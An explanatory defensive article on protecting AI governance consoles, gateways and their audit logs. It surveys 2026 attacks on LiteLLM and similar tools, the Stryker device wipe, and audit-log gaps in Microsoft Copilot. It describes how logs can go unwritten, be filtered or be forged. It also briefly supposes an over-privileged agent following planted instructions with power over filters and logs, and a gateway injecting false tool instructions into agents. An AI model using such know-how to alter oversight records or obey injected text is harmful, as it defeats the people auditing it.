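# Protecting the consoles that govern AI systems, and the logs they keep

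## What is an AI governance console, and what can its administrators do?

An AI governance console is a tool that administrators use to set which AI models run in an organisation, who can use them and under which policies, and to see what the models did. Organisations began to need consoles when they started buying models from several suppliers at once. An application that connects directly to a supplier has to hold that supplier's key, a secret string that authorises requests and charges them to the customer, and a large organisation may run hundreds of such applications. A console brings the keys, policies and records together, which also gives a few people control over both the AI systems and the evidence of what happened in them.

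Engineers at the payments company PayPal built such a system, which Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*. By September 2026, it served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. Sasidharan and colleagues write that direct connections to providers spread long-lived keys across applications and leave no central place to revoke them. They also acknowledge that a system that obtains credentials for every provider is a "high-value target".

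### Four kinds of tool

Four kinds of tool go by the name of console, and one product often combines several of them.

A model registry is a catalogue of the models an organisation may use. PayPal's registry lists who makes each model, where it runs, what it costs and which credential gives access to it. It stores the names of secrets but not their values. Nobody can call a model until it has an enabled entry for a place where it runs.

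An AI gateway is a server that sits between applications and model providers. It holds keys, applies policies and records traffic. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that organisations run on their own machines, gives applications a single address for more than 100 providers. Each application or person gets a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway and has its own budget and list of permitted models. Administrators work in a browser, on pages for models, keys, guardrails (filters that check requests and responses), usage and logs.

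Agent management dashboards are used to manage AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools and other software. Microsoft (2025) announced one, Agent 365, in November 2025, and Microsoft's slide deck *Agent 365* lists it as generally available from 1 May 2026. Its inventory covers other companies' agents as well as Microsoft's own, according to Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*. The dashboard flags agents that await approval, have no owner or carry a security risk. Only AI Administrators and Global Administrators can approve agents or assign owners; people in other roles can view the agents. An administrator can also block an agent, which removes it from everyone who had installed it. For agents built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, however, the block applies only in Copilot Chat, according to the guide *Microsoft Agent 365* (2026), so a blocked agent may still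 be available elsewhere.

Monitoring platforms collect records from all the other tools. Splunk's *Monitoring and governing enterprise AI platforms* is marketing for them, but the problem it describes is real. A company that uses Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot has a separate console for each, with its own vocabulary and retention period. OpenAI's compliance log service, for instance, keeps roughly 30 days of history, so anyone investigating an older event needs a copy saved elsewhere.

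### What an administrator can change

A hypothetical hospital group has one governance console with a gateway inside it. Staff use the console to reach models from three providers: one drafts discharge letters, one summarises referrals, and one answers staff questions about procedures. Four people administer the console, all with the top administrative role. The console writes its audit log, the record of who changed what, to its own database. This arrangement is not careless by ordinary standards, and is roughly what an organisation gets by installing a gateway and keeping the default settings.

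Any of the four can change which model answers. At PayPal, switching the vendor or region behind a model requires no change to the application, and the caller does not need to know where the model runs. This is convenient when a provider fails, but it also means that a hospital administrator could switch the discharge letters to a cheaper or less tested model, and the ward software would keep working as before.

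Administrators can also change system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Some consoles store these prompts. Where an application supplies its own, a gateway that can rewrite requests can still alter what the model reads. PayPal's gateway already edits requests for benign reasons. It adds caching markers to system prompts and, for some uses, masks personal data before a prompt leaves the company. Administrators can also configure guardrails. For example, they can add, loosen or remove a filter that strips patients' names.

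According to LiteLLM's *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)*, the top role "controls everything." Its holder can manage every team and user, assign roles, and create or delete keys for anyone. LiteLLM also offers narrower roles, including a read-only one meant for auditors and finance staff, but the hospital has not used them. The hospital's administrators also enter the three provider keys, and anyone who can replace a provider key can send the hospital's traffic through an account the hospital does not control.

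Finally, administrators control what the logs store and for how long. According to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*, a gateway's request log by default holds only details such as cost, token counts and identity, and administrators choose whether to add the text of prompts and responses. They can turn that storage off for a single team or key while leaving it on for everyone else. LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings* adds that an administrator can change the stored content and the retention period from the browser, with immediate effect, and that the browser setting overrides the configuration file. The page recommends this for organisations where another team controls the file or where changes to it need a long release process. But that process may have been the only point at which a second person looked at the change.

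Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or account can carry out a sensitive operation alone from start to finish. It is meant to break up this kind of concentration, but the hospital has not yet adopted it.

### The control plane and ordinary traffic

Engineers divide systems like these into a control plane, which changes settings and permissions, and a data plane, which carries ordinary requests. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In the hospital, a doctor's request for a draft letter goes through the data plane, while an administrator uses the control plane to choose which model will draft it.

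A bad setting affects every letter until somebody notices, whereas a bad request affects only one. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for how agents reach tools, reflects this difference by putting key management, policy changes, approvals and the export of audit records in a separate "admin plane". Under the specification, production systems must guard that plane with its own login and permission checks, and should ask for extra proof of identity before high-risk approvals.

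In practice the two planes are often barely separated. LiteLLM's standard installation runs both in one container, a single packaged program. *Announcing Componentized Deployments* (Kortam, 2026) describes how this led to an outage even though nobody had changed a setting. Someone opened a usage report covering two years, and the calculation tied up the program so that it didn't answer an automatic health check in time. The hosting system then shut the program down, which also cut off live model traffic. LiteLLM now offers a version that splits the parts, but Kortam labels it experimental, and the single package remains the supported default.

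Where the two planes run separately, the data plane can keep working when the control plane fails. In LiteLLM's *Global Control Plane*, an outage stops central management and reporting, but the regional gateways continue to serve requests. PayPal's gateway likewise keeps its last good set of policies when an update fails to load. For a hospital this is mostly good news, because the letters keep coming, but they are produced under whatever settings were last in force, including wrong ones. PayPal's control plane therefore reports both the policy version an administrator has saved and the version the gateway currently enforces. An investigator needs both, because a change does not always take effect when it is saved.

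### How a record travels

A log pipeline turns an event into the line that an investigator reads on a screen. It has six steps, and different people can usually interfere with each.

| Step | What happens there | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Something happens, and the console's code writes a record or does not | The console's developers; administrators who switch logging on or off |
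| Collector | A program picks up the record and sends it on | Engineers who run the servers |
| Processor | Software reformats, masks, samples or discards records | Whoever edits the pipeline's configuration |
| Store | A database or file store keeps the record | Database administrators; console administrators, through retention settings |
| Index | A lookup structure lets searches find the record | Administrators of the database or monitoring platform |
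| Display | A page or report shows a selection of records | Console administrators, through roles, filters and report settings |

PayPal's records of model requests follow this route closely. The proxy at the front of the gateway writes one line per request, an agent on the same machine sends it to a log service, and from there it goes to a data warehouse. The warehouse arranges the lines by date, caller and model, and a final view removes duplicates before anyone sees them.

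The steps between the console and the log store deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Many companies move logs with the collector from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes a design in which a processor may add or remove fields, discard records or generate new data. These are legitimate operations, used for example to mask patients' names. But they also mean that a record can change or disappear between the console and the store without anyone touching the database.

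LiteLLM's *Maximum Retention Period for Spend Logs* describes two independent rules for routinely deleting stored request logs, one by age and one by size. Both are off by default. Under the size rule, a scheduled job deletes the oldest entries first once the tables exceed a set limit, so a burst of traffic can shorten the period the logs cover.

The display can also omit records that are still in the store. According to Splunk's *Remove indexes and indexed data*, Splunk's delete command hides events from later searches but leaves the data in place. By default, even the administrator role can't use this command, which is reserved for a special role. This is a sensible precaution, and its strength depends on who can assign that role. For the hospital, an empty search result is therefore weak evidence that a record doesn't exist.

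### A log kept as evidence

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Most logs are used for tasks such as finding faults, tuning performance or dividing up costs, and losing a few lines from them usually matters little. An audit log is kept as evidence of who or what did which action, when and under whose authority, so even one missing line may matter. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) objects to treating audit as ordinary logging with a compliance label, and calls for records designed from the start for auditors, regulators and incident responders.

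PayPal uses its request records for cost reports and usage analysis, and logs control-plane changes in a separate activity record that its software can only add to. For policy changes, the system writes the record and the change in one database transaction, so neither can take effect without the other. This protects well against policy changes accidentally going unrecorded. However, someone who can write directly to a console's underlying database can bypass the software's add-only rule, and the hospital's audit log is stored in such a database.

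Protecting a log means protecting its settings and tools as well as its entries. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, counts log settings and audit reports as audit information and also protects logging tools. By that standard, the hospital's retention setting needs as much protection as the log entries. NHI Management Group's *Why do audit platforms need their own access controls?*, an advisory page that offers no data, says that one administrator can often change retention, search results and exports in the same place. One administrator at the hospital can do all of this.

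A log can fail as evidence by lacking integrity or completeness, and the two failures need different remedies. A log has integrity if its records are the ones originally written, unaltered, and it is complete if it records every event it should. Suppose one of the four administrators switches off the patient-name filter at 02:10 and restores it at 02:40. If someone later edits the entry to show a colleague's name, the log has lost its integrity. If the console never wrote an entry, the log is incomplete and misleading even though every record in it is genuine, and checking those records one by one will not reveal the gap.

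PayPal's request records had gaps of this sort. An early design queued usage events in memory and silently lost them when the queue filled, retries ran out, a server shut down or a user disconnected early. The engineers moved the record to the front proxy's own log. Now a hard crash of the proxy loses at most the few seconds of entries not yet written out, and the failure of a whole machine can lose a few seconds of entries not yet sent.

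A log's completeness also depends on what it is set up to record. LiteLLM's *Audit Logs* describes an audit log that tracks changes to keys, teams, users and models. Guardrails and log retention are not on that list, so the log could work as specified and still have no record that someone turned off a filter. An administrator who controls the configuration can also turn off the audit log itself.

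An audit log can be complete and unaltered and still contain entries that were false when written. Before version 1.84.0, LiteLLM accepted a caller's statement of who had made a change and recorded that name in the audit log without checking whether the caller had permission to speak for anyone else. Newer versions ignore such statements unless an administrator has allowed them for that key or its team.

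### Five sources of harm

The hospital's console and its log face five kinds of threat. The first is an outside intruder who gets in with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The console then treats the intruder as whichever administrator the account belongs to. The second is a dishonest insider. Any of the four administrators, or an engineer who maintains the database, can misuse the access the hospital gave them. The third is a compromised supplier, which can introduce altered code through an update to the console or to one of its many components. That code runs with the console's own keys, even when everyone at the hospital behaves properly.

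Some failures have no culprit because faulty software caused them, as with PayPal's leaking queue and the usage report that took down live traffic. These faults affect evidence as well as reliability, because an investigator who finds a gap in the log must work out whether someone deleted the record or the system dropped it. When a log often loses lines by accident, deliberate deletions are harder to recognize.

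The newest source of risk is an AI agent with access. Gateways already serve agents as well as people. LiteLLM's uses the same virtual keys for tools and agents as for models, and PayPal's engineers are extending theirs to autonomous agents. Suppose the hospital has an agent watch the monthly bill, and an administrator in a hurry issues it a key with the top role when read-only access would have been enough. The agent may then misread its task, or follow instructions that someone has planted in the text it reads, with the same powers over models, filters and logs as the four people who are supposed to supervise it.

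## Why do attackers go after these consoles?

A governance console brings together access that would otherwise be spread across many applications, which is why organisations install it and why attackers target it. An intruder who controls one gets many credentials, can change many systems at once and can see the traffic passing through it. Several companies recorded attacks on such tools during 2026, and most of the intruders they saw wanted keys or computing power.

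### What one break-in gives an intruder

An intruder who gets into the hospital group's console gets all three provider keys, plus the virtual keys that staff and applications use at the gateway. If the group's referral summariser connected directly to its provider, an intruder who got into the summariser would get one provider key and could read one kind of document. Clark (2026), writing for the security company Sysdig in *CVE-2026-42208*, says that a single stored record in a LiteLLM gateway often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's model service. Clark compares the theft of such a database to the takeover of a company's cloud account.

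The cloud security company Wiz calls this "credential concentration". Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* adds that a gateway may also have permissions in its operator's cloud and connections to internal tools, so a break-in can spread to systems that have little to do with AI.

Attackers can easily sell the keys, but the settings matter more to the hospital's patients. An intruder could use the console to switch off the patient-name filter or change the model used for every discharge letter.

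Every referral also passes through the gateway, so an intruder there can copy the text. The hospital can replace a stolen key quickly, but it cannot take back a copied referral. The intruder may also be able to change the answers that come back. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a demonstration in which a compromised gateway inserted false tool instructions into the traffic of coding agents.

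### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described intrusions into three tools that companies use to run AI systems. LiteLLM is an AI gateway, RAGFlow finds documents and supplies them to models, and Kestra runs automated workflows of many kinds.

Microsoft has high confidence that the LiteLLM intruder came in through the gateway's exposed web interface. The evidence is consistent with an attack on two flaws, a test function that ran commands without checking them and a web component that could let a caller past the login. The intruder took provider keys, the master key (the gateway's top credential) and the database connection details, then used those details to go after the stored records of models and virtual keys. The intruder also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency, removed other miners' scheduled jobs and left a way to get back in. Wiz notes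 that other researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to the same two flaws.

In the RAGFlow case, the intruder changed the application so that it copied each newly entered provider key to an outside server. An owner who replaced a leaked key through the same page would have given the intruder the new key too. Microsoft found no mining software there. It is confident that the intruder got in through the exposed application, but has low confidence about which flaw was responsible.

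Kestra's login check probably failed, which let an outsider create workflows without an account. These workflows searched neighbouring containers for passwords and cloud keys and started a cryptocurrency miner. A later workflow saved the data it collected in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer separate files for an investigator to find.

Microsoft's first recommendation is to "Treat AI gateways as Tier-0 secrets stores." Tier 0 is its term for the systems that control everything else, such as the servers that check every employee's login. For the hospital, this would mean keeping the administrative pages off the public internet and requiring a login on every route. Microsoft also recommends giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit, moving provider keys to a separate secret store, and letting the gateway connect only to the outside addresses it needs. That last restriction could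 have hindered all three intruders, because each relied on the compromised server to send data out or download software.

### LiteLLM's record in 2026

In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the public internet, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. Of those 294, 191 required no authentication at all, and the other 103 checked for a key, but their owners had never changed the example. Wiz said that two common ways of installing LiteLLM still came with the example key in place. The hospital kept its default settings, so its administrators should first check whether their gateway accepts the example key.

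On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The altered versions searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a credential exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their release process. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and describes it as part of a campaign that had already hit Trivy and software from the security company Checkmarx.

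Accounts of the scale differ. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads and put the time between upload and quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, though LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed during a period of more than five hours. FutureSearch, which says it was the first to report the malware to PyPI, counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the registry. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times a day.

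The damage depended heavily on how people installed the software. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of 2,337 other packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the altered versions. LiteLLM's official container image specified exact versions of its components, and the company says customers who ran it were unaffected. If the hospital used that image, its gateway would have been safe, but a hospital programmer who installed the latest LiteLLM on a laptop that morning could still have lost every credential on the machine.

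Attackers also responded quickly when researchers published flaws in the gateway. One flaw, CVE-2026-42208 (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws), was in the check that decides whether a caller's key is valid, and it let outsiders read the gateway's database without a valid key. Clark recorded the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours and seven minutes after it appeared in GitHub's global database of security advisories. LiteLLM had posted the flaw on its own project page almost four days before it appeared in GitHub's database, so anyone watching that page had more than five days to act before the first recorded attempt.

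The attacker asked for the virtual keys, the provider credentials and the gateway's secret settings, but ignored the tables that list users and teams. Clark did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards and calls the episode "not a confirmed compromise".

Honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to record attacks, provide data over a longer period. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative functions from 73 internet addresses between February and June 2026, or roughly 26 a day across all the decoys. There may have been fewer than 73 attackers, since the one Clark followed appears to have used two addresses. Some requests tried to create a new administrator, and others tried to delete models.

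Zenity Labs' article is named after a flaw in LiteLLM's administrator roles, which the researchers reproduced in their own lab. The attackers they recorded used simpler methods. Most sent no key or tried a well-known default, and Zenity Labs saw none use a read-only account. A private master key would have blocked most of this traffic.

The table below compares the publication dates of three flaws with the first attacks that researchers saw.

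| The check that failed | Publication in 2026 | First attack seen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person changing settings is an administrator (CVE-2026-35029) | 6 April | 7 April | Zenity Labs |
| Whether a caller's key is valid (CVE-2026-42208) | 20 April on LiteLLM's page; 24 April in GitHub's global database | 26 April | Clark |
| Whether a token for reaching connected tools is genuine (CVE-2026-59822) | 8 July | 7 July | Wiz, as reported by Expert Insights |

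The one-day gap in the first row is less alarming than it looks because Zenity Labs saw only general probing of the settings function on 7 April. Requests that matched the published flaw arrived in May. In the third case, the attack came before publication but ten weeks after LiteLLM released a fix. Wiz warns that attackers often work from the fix, which anyone can read in an open-source project. The hospital therefore shouldn't wait for a public warning before installing an update.

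AI may be making it easier to find such flaws and to learn how a product works internally. Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to examine LiteLLM's code. Clark suggests that the attacker in April either had read the layout of LiteLLM's database beforehand or had help from a language model. Microsoft saw features of AI-assisted programming in some of the intruders' software, but drew no conclusion about who or what had written it.

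### The attack on Stryker

An intruder can also do great damage with a management tool that works as designed. On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that security researchers at Cisco Talos think the attackers probably got into Microsoft Intune, the console Stryker used to manage its computers and phones. The attackers then reportedly reset the devices with Intune's remote-wipe function, which companies normally use when someone loses a laptop or leaves the job.

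Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. Some operations that needed personalised implants were also rescheduled because shipments were late. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, Stryker told regulators that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings.

The largest figures come from the attackers, a group called Handala. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, the group claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data, and said that Stryker had to close offices in 79 countries. Handala had reason to exaggerate. The US Justice Department later seized websites, including some with Handala's name, that it tied to psychological operations by Iran's intelligence ministry. McCann (2026) reports in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft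 Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* that Stryker said its investigators had found no sign that anyone took data.

An unnamed source gave the news site BleepingComputer a lower figure. According to the security company SOCRadar's summary of that account, the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, or more than 400 a minute. The source also said the attackers had taken over one administrator account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account, which has the most powerful role in a Microsoft environment. SOCRadar notes that Stryker has not publicly confirmed this sequence of events.

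Stryker at first reported no malware, but later in the investigation, on 23 March, it said that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The attack therefore did involve malware, although the file could not spread and its use does not rule out the misuse of Intune.

Intune manages devices rather than AI models, so the case supports only part of the concentration argument. It suggests that one account in a management console can change thousands of systems before anyone reacts. Global Administrator is also one of the two roles that can approve agents in Microsoft's Agent 365, so in a company that uses both products, an attacker with that role could wipe the laptops and approve new AI agents.

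A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to give administrators narrower roles and require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping a device. The hospital's console has neither protection.

### How well does the evidence fit?

Cryptocurrency mining fits the concentration argument poorly. Mining software can run on almost any server, so the chance to mine does not explain why someone would choose an AI gateway. The LiteLLM intruder removed other miners' jobs, which criminals commonly do on any machine they can reach.

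The thefts are better evidence. Wiz saw intruders extract LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running program, which requires knowledge of that product. In the same sessions, the intruders asked a model to name itself. They could use the answer to work out whose account they had reached and decide whether to steal the key, run their own requests at the owner's expense or move on. Together with Clark's attacker and the altered RAGFlow application, these cases show that some attackers come specifically for the concentrated keys. Others would probably have attacked any exposed server.

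None of these accounts describes an intruder altering an AI system's audit log, but intruders did hide their work in other ways. Wiz saw one delete a miner's installation files while the miner kept running. It saw others store their commands on an outside website, which kept the commands out of the application's logs.

Audit logs may still be at risk. A decoy server has no patients and no past decisions that anyone needs to conceal, so it mostly attracts people who want keys or processors. It also cannot catch insiders such as a dishonest hospital administrator, who already have accounts and often have the strongest motive to change a log because it records their actions. Theft by outsiders is better documented, but these studies cannot show how often insiders change records.

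Much of the data also concerns LiteLLM. It is popular (Wiz found it in about a third of cloud environments), and attackers can study its code as easily as defenders can. Wiz also recorded attacks on Flowise, LangChain, Langflow and other AI tools, so the problem extends beyond one product. But both Wiz's scan and the honeypots concern servers that anyone on the internet can reach. The 9.6% figure is a share of exposed gateways, and the share among all gateways may be quite different. The figure is a poor guide to the risk for a console that staff can reach only from inside the hospital's network, or for one that a supplier runs for its customers.

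Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products, namely Microsoft, Wiz, Sysdig, Zenity and Obsidian Security, and the articles by Microsoft and Wiz recommend their own. These companies have an incentive to choose dramatic cases and present them as a trend. However, they also report some facts that make their stories less dramatic, such as Clark's statement that nobody had confirmed a compromise. PyPI and CISA, which do not sell security products, support some of the evidence. PyPI documented the March package compromise, and by September 2026 CISA had added at least two LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

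### Would scattered keys be safer?

Even if concentration attracts attackers, removing the hospital's gateway and giving the keys back to individual applications would still leave the keys open to theft. The malware in the March package compromise collected credentials from whatever computers had installed the package, including ordinary laptops and the servers that build software. Scattered keys are also hard to revoke, as PayPal's engineers noted.

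Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* argues that a compromised agent cannot bypass the gateway's identity checks, usage limits and content rules, because they run outside the agent's own code. This holds only if the agent has no other route to the model. An agent that still has its own provider key, for example, could call the model directly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 hospital applications each hold a copy of the same provider key, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If only the console holds the key, the main risk is a break-in there. Even if attackers' interest made that risk five times as high as for an ordinary application, it would be 10%, so the key would be much safer in the console.

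A break-in at the console exposes the keys for all three providers, while a leak from one application usually exposes one, so the hospital stands to lose more from the break-in. It could further reduce the harm from each application leak by giving each of the 40 applications a separate key with its own spending limit. Somebody would then have to issue, track and cancel 40 keys, and a gateway's virtual keys exist largely to make that work manageable.

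The calculation also covers only keys. At the hospital, a thief who takes over an administrator's console account gains control over the applications' filters and the audit log, whereas a key stolen from one application gives no control over the log or the other applications' filters. This added risk comes from how the hospital set up its console, which could store all the keys in one place without giving the same four people control over the filters and the log.

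## How can an oversight tool alter or lose the record it keeps?

A record can fail in five ways between an event and an investigator's screen. The console's code may never write it, a collector may lose it, a processor may change it, the component that writes it may write something false, or an administrator may remove it through a setting. Faulty software or a setting that worked as designed caused most of the documented cases. Researchers have made an AI gateway falsify the traffic passing through it, but the evidence that people do this in practice is much weaker.

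The hospital's patient-name filter was off from 02:10 to 02:40. To investigate, someone needs the log entries for the two settings changes, which should identify the administrator, and the request records from that period, which should show which letters left the hospital with patient names in them.

### Records never written

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files on an employee's behalf. Microsoft's audit log should name each file Copilot reads, but on 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes did not. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the log left out a file when Copilot summarised it without linking to it in the answer. An employee could cause this on purpose, but it also happened by chance, and Korman found it while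 testing something else.

Korman calls the resulting log empty, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* explains more exactly that Copilot's entry existed but did not name the file. An investigator searching for the file would find nothing, while one reading through an employee's Copilot entries might notice an entry with no file attached. The behaviour suggests that the software listed the files linked in the answer, when it should have listed the files Copilot had opened.

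Korman reported the flaw immediately. Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to disclose the flaw. It also declined to issue a CVE number. It first said that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft's published policy said otherwise. Microsoft then said that it had rated the flaw "important", and that only "critical" flaws in its cloud services qualify. Korman concedes that this answer fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. According to heise's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had adopted the policy a year earlier to be more open after attackers stole a master key to its cloud.

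Microsoft's first argument makes sense only for a flaw that stops doing harm once the supplier has fixed it. The fix does not fill in the file names missing from the log, so customers needed to stop treating the log for that period as complete. If the hospital had used Copilot that summer, its investigator could have searched for a patient's file, found no entry and wrongly concluded that nobody had read the file through Copilot. Korman raises the same concern about organisations that rely on Microsoft's log to meet the requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

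The gap was probably open for at least a year. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, as heise notes. The fix seems to work. When Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot for a summary without a link, the audit record listed the files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* was automatically labeled "unintentional", which fits a software flaw. Some employees may have exploited the flaw deliberately, but the log is unlikely to identify them.

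A second Microsoft case is closer to the hospital's console, because the missing log entries were for administrative changes. Copilot Studio is a tool for building and managing AI agents, and Microsoft lists the changes to agents that it logs. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test in which researchers created an agent, made some of the listed changes, waited 24 hours and searched the log. They found no entries for sharing the agent, publishing it, changing how its users log in, or changing whether it records conversations. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

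Microsoft fixed all four by 5 October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the repair. But by mid-November, entries for the login and conversation-log settings were again missing in some tests. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, while Datadog Security Labs reported that it was continuing. A log that passes a test can apparently fail it a month later. The researchers noticed the missing entries only because they knew exactly which changes they had made, which an investigator at the hospital would not know.

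### Records lost in collection

A console can write every record correctly and still lose some on the way to storage. This happened on a large scale at Microsoft in September 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, which draws on the company's own review. Microsoft's engineers released a fix for a bug in the log collection service, and the fix triggered another bug in the monitoring agents (small programs that upload log data, not AI agents). From about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, some of these agents stopped uploading properly.

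Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which was to repeatedly restart the agents or the servers they ran on. It could not recover some of the data.

News reports put the length of the gap at anywhere from two weeks to a month, partly because it varied by service. According to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024), sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's login service, and security alerts in Sentinel, its monitoring platform, were potentially incomplete from 5 September to 3 October. Logs from Microsoft's interfaces for healthcare data had gaps between 7 and 20 September. The services kept running throughout, so users had no reason to complain. A hospital in the same position would have kept producing discharge letters while its log was missing entries.

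The incident also led Microsoft to charge some customers too little, according to Mitiga, because records from a service that signs software were missing. Comparing those bills with the logs probably wouldn't have revealed the gap, because both lacked the same records. The hospital would have a similar problem if it checked its gateway's request log against the gateway's own cost report. An invoice from the model provider would be a better check, because the provider counts the requests itself.

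Microsoft handled disclosure better here than it did with Copilot a year later. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back the change that caused the fault and contacted every affected customer. Mitiga still advised companies not to assume their logs were complete just because Microsoft hadn't contacted them.

A notice also has to reach the right person. The archived entry *Multiple Services* (cloudscout.one, 2024) states that only a Global Administrator or someone with a special privacy role could open the message about the missing logs. Microsoft had reason to restrict a message about one customer's data, but an investigator without either role might never learn of the gap, and a Global Administrator under suspicion would have received the notice.

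Sending logs to another company adds one more place to lose them. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a loss that, like Microsoft's own, was caused by a fault. A background task that delivered Microsoft 365 data to WatchGuard's security monitoring service stopped working properly on the afternoon of Saturday 24 January and did not recover for more than 56 hours. Microsoft's built-in alerts continued, so customers lost only part of their monitoring.

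### Records changed in processing

Administrators often have good reasons to change records before storing them. For example, the hospital should not keep a copy of every discharge letter in each of its monitoring tools. LiteLLM's *Logging* describes a setting that keeps the text of prompts and responses out of outside logging services but still sends details such as cost. Another setting removes the identity of the key, user and team from the records that some services receive. If the first setting were on, the investigator could learn from the outside services that the gateway handled letters between 02:10 and 02:40, but not whether the letters contained names.

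Callers can reduce the record too. An application can turn off LiteLLM's logging entirely for a particular request, unless an administrator has blocked this option. A caller can cancel redaction, however, only if an administrator has allowed it for that key or team. These defaults favour privacy but suit an audit log badly, because the application whose behaviour the log should capture can opt out of it. Bifrost, another AI gateway, is stricter about whether the log stores content. It ignores a caller's request to change this setting unless an administrator has allowed such changes.

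Filtering removes parts of a record, often to save space. Each of LiteLLM's request records contains a block of details, most of which is usually a 7-kilobyte copy of the model's price entry. Administrators can list the details they want to keep, and according to LiteLLM, the gateway then drops all the others, including ones that appear in only a few records. If an administrator forgot to list the guardrail details, the database would have no record of which filters had run. If the list also omitted user and team identities, an investigator could not use the request records to work out who had held a deleted key. The filter applies only to the gateway's database, so an outside logging service would still receive the full details.

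Sampling keeps only a share of the records, which is enough to estimate average cost but not to establish what happened to one patient. Suppose the hospital stores one request record in ten, chosen at random, and the gateway handled 12 letters while the filter was off. The chance that the log contains no record of any of them is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Even if one or two were recorded, the investigator could not identify the other patients.

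Redaction, filtering and sampling are settings, and an investigator can usually find out that they were in use. A flaw in the processing software can also change records, even if nobody configured the software to do so. Fluent Bit is a widely used open-source program that collects, processes and forwards log records to a store or monitoring platform. It gives each record a tag that helps determine where the record goes. *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (CERT Coordination Center, November 2025) describes flaws reported by Uri Katz of Oligo Security, several of which involve tags.

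Under some configurations, Fluent Bit did not properly check whether a sender had logged in, so an outsider could submit forged records. It also accepted tags that matched only the beginning of the expected one, and failed to reject unsafe characters in tags. Either flaw could let someone insert false records or send real ones to the wrong destination. Another missing check let a tag direct output to files outside the log folder. Oligo Security's *Critical vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit expose cloud environments to remote takeover* says this flaw enabled log tampering and had left systems exposed for more than eight years. A fifth flaw could crash the program or let an attacker run code in it.

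If the hospital's log pipeline had used a vulnerable version, someone on its network might have added an entry that blamed a colleague for the change at 02:10. The forged entry would have reached the store by the same route as the genuine ones, so the forger would not have needed access to the console or the database. If the console had kept its own copy of the log, the investigator could still have exposed the forgery by comparing that copy with the store.

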